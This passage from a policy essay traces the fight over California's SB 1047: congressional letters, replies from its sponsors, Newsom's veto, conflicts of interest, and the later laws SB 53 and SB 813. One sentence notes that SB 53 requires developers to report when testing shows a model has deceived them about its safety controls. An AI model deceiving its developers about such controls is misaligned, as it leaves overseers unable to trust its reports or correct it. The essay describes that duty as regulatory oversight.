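Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, a day after Li's op-ed. Her letter, which the committee's Democrats published, does not mention the op-ed but makes a similar argument about open models. She wrote that if the bill made developers liable for other people's misuse, they would stop releasing their models and smaller companies would lose access. She also thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could turn off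 at any time. She did not mention students or universities.

Unlike Li, Lofgren cited research to support her claim, which was that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. She referred to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. The paper concluded that existing research was too thin to tell how much open models added to risks such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, so it doesn't show that the danger is small.

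She also wrote that most of the discoveries behind modern AI came from open source and open science, citing the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017. The example shows the value of publishing ideas, which SB 1047 did not restrict, but it is weaker evidence for the value of publishing a finished model's weights.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they argued that developers could not completely control what people did with their products and could hardly certify certain outcomes without undermining users' rights, including privacy. The privacy point was new and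 made some sense under the July text, because a developer vouching for a result has a reason to watch its customers closely. But the bill had never required complete control, and Wiener announced the change to reasonable care that same day.

Pelosi followed on 16 August, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger would either save*. She presented Li as a leading authority and drew on the warning in the op-ed about harm to the public sector, academia and "little tech". She closed by saying that California should enable "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", as quoted in the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024). Defeating SB 1047 could at most have removed one obstacle for universities, but it would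 not have given them the chips or money that Li had said they lacked.

Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again on 19 August, this time to Speaker Rivas, in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats also published. They credited Wiener with "great improvements" and attached a staff memo on the amendments. They no longer raised the kill switch, but they still expected the bill to push developers towards closed models and still thought the science too immature for such a restrictive law.

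As evidence of that immaturity, they cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by three Stanford researchers, and said it had debunked claims that language models showed emergent capabilities and "sparks of artificial general intelligence". The researchers had argued more narrowly that when some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, this often results from how people score the tests.

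Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If only a fully correct answer earns credit, the model's expected score is *p*⁵, which jumps from 3 percent to 59 percent as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The ability is real under either scoring method, but scoring each digit would have shown it developing gradually. If dangerous abilities also develop this gradually, they should be easier to forecast, which would make SB 1047's risk assessments more practical.

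As an alternative, the two members proposed federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They thought a California law would do little because people could publish a dangerous model in another state. They underestimated the bill's reach beyond the state, though their argument is stronger for foreign developers with no business in California.

### Replies from Wiener and a sponsor

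Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren's first letter on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He told her that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had released a model openly. He called the bill "clear" on this, but it became clear only after the August amendments.

Lofgren had complained that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had recently published a detailed draft, and that lawmakers who waited for complete standards would never pass anything. He also rejected the charge that he was neglecting deepfakes and discrimination, explaining that California's legislature usually considers such problems in separate bills and that about 30 AI bills were still moving through it.

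Encode Justice, a youth organisation and one of the bill's three sponsors, answered Pelosi and the eight House members the following week. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi called it "outright false" that developers would have to follow NIST guidance that did not exist. Gandhi argued that the bill did not make the guidance compulsory and that NIST had released guidance in July. Wiener had been more careful, acknowledging that the document on misuse was a draft.

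Gandhi's argument about open models relied on the limited shutdown duty and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Neither provision resolves the objection that the original developer remained responsible for copies that others modified for less than that. He presented CalCompute as a way to give academic researchers computing power, although the bill provided only for a plan to create it.

Gandhi cited academics much as Pelosi had. He told the members of Congress to listen first to Bengio and Hinton, and quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who had studied Silicon Valley's economy, as saying that reasonable regulation would not drive the industry away. Saxenian's expertise was directly relevant to that forecast, while Bengio's and Hinton's was more relevant to what AI might become able to do than to how companies would react to a law.

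### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a message to the state Senate on 29 September. He thought the main question was whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing or on a system's actual risks. He wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

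Li had also objected to the threshold, but for a different reason. She thought a model's size had nothing to do with harms such as bias and deepfakes, while Newsom thought the law might miss some dangerous models. His objection was a reason to cover smaller models as well, which could have brought university researchers closer to regulation instead of protecting them from it.

He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. This objection resembles Andrew Ng's argument for regulating applications. The bill's duties did apply to a model regardless of its everyday use, but they concerned only the risk of critical harm.

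Newsom also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. The University of California researchers had called AI risk forecasting unscientific, and the Berkeley-led letter had asked for evidence-based regulation. But Newsom did not accept that the risks were too speculative to act on, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell had made the same point about Congress in August.

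Newsom hardly mentioned universities in his veto message. He credited the state's research and education institutions with helping to make California a leader in AI, and promised to work with academics on future rules. He warned in general terms that the bill might curtail innovation. He said nothing about students, the kill switch, open-weight models or liability for other people's misuse, and he did not name Li or any of the letters.

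Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He would have welcomed the criticism while the bill could still be amended.

### Did the letters influence the veto?

Lofgren had told Wiener in her letter that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom's veto message used exactly those words to describe federal work on AI guidance. Someone who drafted the message had probably read her letter, or a later one that repeated the phrase. The shared wording doesn't show that her arguments persuaded Newsom, who disagreed with her about leaving the matter to the federal government. Lofgren (2024) welcomed the veto the same day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member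 Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI*, again asking for a framework based on "empirical data".

Other overlaps are less informative. Newsom wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a figure the California Chamber of Commerce had used in August. But the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also used it in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The figure came from a Forbes list of privately held companies, so it left out Google and Meta.

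Li's influence is harder to judge. Newsom had said publicly in mid-September that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open source, so he knew the argument even though he left it out of his veto message. He could have heard it from Li, from Pelosi or from the many companies making the same case. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li would help lead a group advising the state on AI. That shows he valued her advice, but he might have chosen her for her standing in the field regardless of the op-ed.

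Newsom was also under pressure from people outside academia. KQED reported that opponents had rallied Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi to help defeat the bill, and OpenAI had warned that companies might leave California. Newsom may have had political reasons that he left out of his veto message. The public documents don't show whether the academic letters helped change his mind or gave him arguments for a decision he already wanted to make.

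Newsom vetoed the bill despite the supporters' letters, but the letters may have encouraged him to acknowledge the risk of catastrophe and promise another attempt at legislation.

### Who had a stake in the outcome?

Both sides questioned their opponents' independence, with some justification. The best-known case involves Li's startup, World Labs. Three months before her op-ed, Fortune (2024) reported that World Labs' investors included Andreessen Horowitz and Radical Ventures. Both firms helped lead its initial funding of $230 million, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Li was on temporary leave from her Stanford professorship but still oversaw the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

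Andreessen Horowitz argued in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter sent to Wiener four days before Li's op-ed, that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*, Brice (2024) described Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, as a particularly forceful critic. Casado was also an early investor in World Labs, according to the introduction to *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), a conversation between Li, Casado and Torenberg.

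These ties gave Li a possible reason to oppose the bill, but her company's direct interest was probably modest, because training one covered model would have cost more than 40 percent of World Labs' initial funding. The bill could have hurt the company more by reducing the supply of models it could build on. Li had also been asking for public investment in academic AI before anyone reported on the startup, and that request did not obviously help her investors.

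Several other opponents had commercial interests. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, two of the Berkeley professors who asked for a veto, had co-founded Databricks, which released an open-weight language model in March 2024. Yann LeCun worked for Meta, and Andrew Ng ran an investment fund. They may understand open-model businesses better than other academics, and may also profit from rules that favour those businesses.

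On the other side, *Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated Bengio's op-ed. The magazine did not say whether the office helped with the text or only put Bengio in touch with its editors. The campaign for the bill hosted both academic letters of support on its website, which probably featured only academics who favoured the bill. Anthony Aguirre signed one of those letters as a physicist while helping to run an organisation that campaigned for the bill.

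Critics also pointed to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The center's action fund sponsored the bill, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sold AI safety tools and might have gained customers if the bill had passed. He announced in July 2024 that he would give up his stake in the company.

Brice noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's House seat and might one day run against her daughter for it. There is no evidence that this affected Pelosi's position on the bill.

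A writer's ties matter more when readers have to take a claim on trust. Readers can check Li's claim that covered models needed a kill switch against the bill's text, regardless of who her investors are. Her forecast that academic AI would suffer depends more on her judgement, since she cited no study, so a reader who knows that Andreessen Horowitz is one of her investors can reasonably want more evidence. Similarly, anyone can check the $100 million threshold without trusting Bengio, but his prediction that the bill would encourage long-term innovation rests largely on his word.

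Ties also affect how many independent opinions a lawmaker hears. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* observed that the House members' arguments appeared to echo those of Meta and venture capitalists. Pelosi repeated Li, and CalChamber quoted both Li and Lofgren. A legislator who counted all of these as separate findings would have overestimated the evidence. Wiener's office and the sponsors likewise cited Bengio and Hinton many times, but the repeated citations added no new evidence.

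### The report Li helped to write

Newsom's advisory group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. The report did not endorse any particular bill.

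The group distinguished between thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities and its effects after release. It considered training compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but thought lawmakers should usually combine it with other measures. The group was more favourable to compute thresholds than Li's op-ed or Newsom's message, but agreed with both that size alone was a poor guide to risk.

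Its view of evidence differed more sharply from the opponents' case. The group argued that lawmakers could act on sound predictions as well as on harm that had already happened. It pointed out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous damage. The final report also found that evidence of AI contributing to biological and other weapons risks had grown since March. Lofgren and the University of California researchers had treated such risks as hypothetical in 2024. The report's passage on these risks is hard to read as anything other than a warning, though Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted it in *What They Are Saying* to promote a new bill.

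On openness, the group mainly recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that outside researchers who test models in good faith have legal protection. That protection would help academics who study closed models, who can otherwise be sued or lose their accounts under a company's terms of use. They would still not have access to the models' weights, which Li had said students needed.

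The report does not prove that Li changed her mind. She wrote the op-ed alone but shared responsibility for the report, and a person can object to one bill while supporting disclosure rules. Her op-ed had not discussed whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

### SB 53 and SB 813

Wiener used the report to support SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Stuart Russell backed the bill, complaining in the same press release that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than "sandwich shops". SB 53 was much weaker than the bill Russell had supported a year earlier. The table compares SB 53 with what each side had wanted in 2024.

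| Request in 2024 | Made by | Result in SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for other people's misuse | Li; Lofgren | No new liability for harm |
| No shutdown requirement | Li; Lofgren | None |
| Action on deepfakes and bias | Li; Lofgren | Not included; other bills dealt with deepfakes |
| Public computing for research | Li; Lofgren and Eshoo supported CalCompute | A plan that depends on later funding |
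| Protection for whistleblowers | Bengio and colleagues; Lofgren and Eshoo | Included |
| Public information about safety practices | Lofgren and Eshoo; the bill's supporters | Included |
| A legal duty of reasonable care | *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*; Lessig | Not included |

SB 53 closely resembles the parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had praised in August 2024: whistleblower protection, CalCompute and public reporting. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked SB 1047's congressional critics soon after the veto to enact the whistleblower protections they had said they supported.

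Li and the other opponents therefore got most of what they wanted on liability. The supporters got disclosure, but not the duty of care meant to make companies act on what they disclosed. Unlike SB 1047, the law also specifies that developers must report when testing shows that a model has deceived them about its safety controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it kept the computing threshold he had criticised a year earlier, which casts some doubt on how much the size threshold had mattered to him. The law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. Those changes partly answer his complaint, but the law still doesn't cover small, specialised models that are dangerous. The lighter duties may have mattered more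 to him than a better threshold, or the working group may have persuaded him that a computing threshold was good enough for a disclosure rule.

SB 53 also dropped the $100 million cost condition, so it gives universities less protection than SB 1047 would have as computing gets cheaper. The consequences would be milder, because a university that exceeded the threshold would mainly have to publish information and report incidents.

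On 17 April 2025, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig and 17 others signed a letter supporting a different approach, SB 813. Fathom (2025), an organisation that promoted the bill, published the letter. Under the draft described in the letter, the Attorney General would accredit independent expert bodies to write safety standards and assess developers against them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers who took part would receive "certain legal protections under state law".

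This fits awkwardly with what the four had written in 2024. They had warned that nobody could rely on voluntary commitments, and Lessig had seen no good reason to let developers disclaim liability for critical harms. The draft of SB 813 was voluntary and offered reduced liability to companies that joined. But unlike a promise made at a summit, it would give companies afraid of lawsuits a selfish reason to submit to outside checks. The signatories also acknowledged that they disagreed about which further policies were needed, so some may have seen SB 813 as an addition to stronger rules.

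The legislature changed the bill considerably before Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency, instead of the Attorney General, chooses and regulates the outside bodies, now called independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The two laws revive the idea of outside checking, which SB 1047 would have required every year and SB 53 left out.

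An organisation must also convince the agency that it has the expertise and methods to evaluate AI risks. This requirement addresses the University of California researchers' complaint about unscientific assessments. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what expertise and methods are sufficient.
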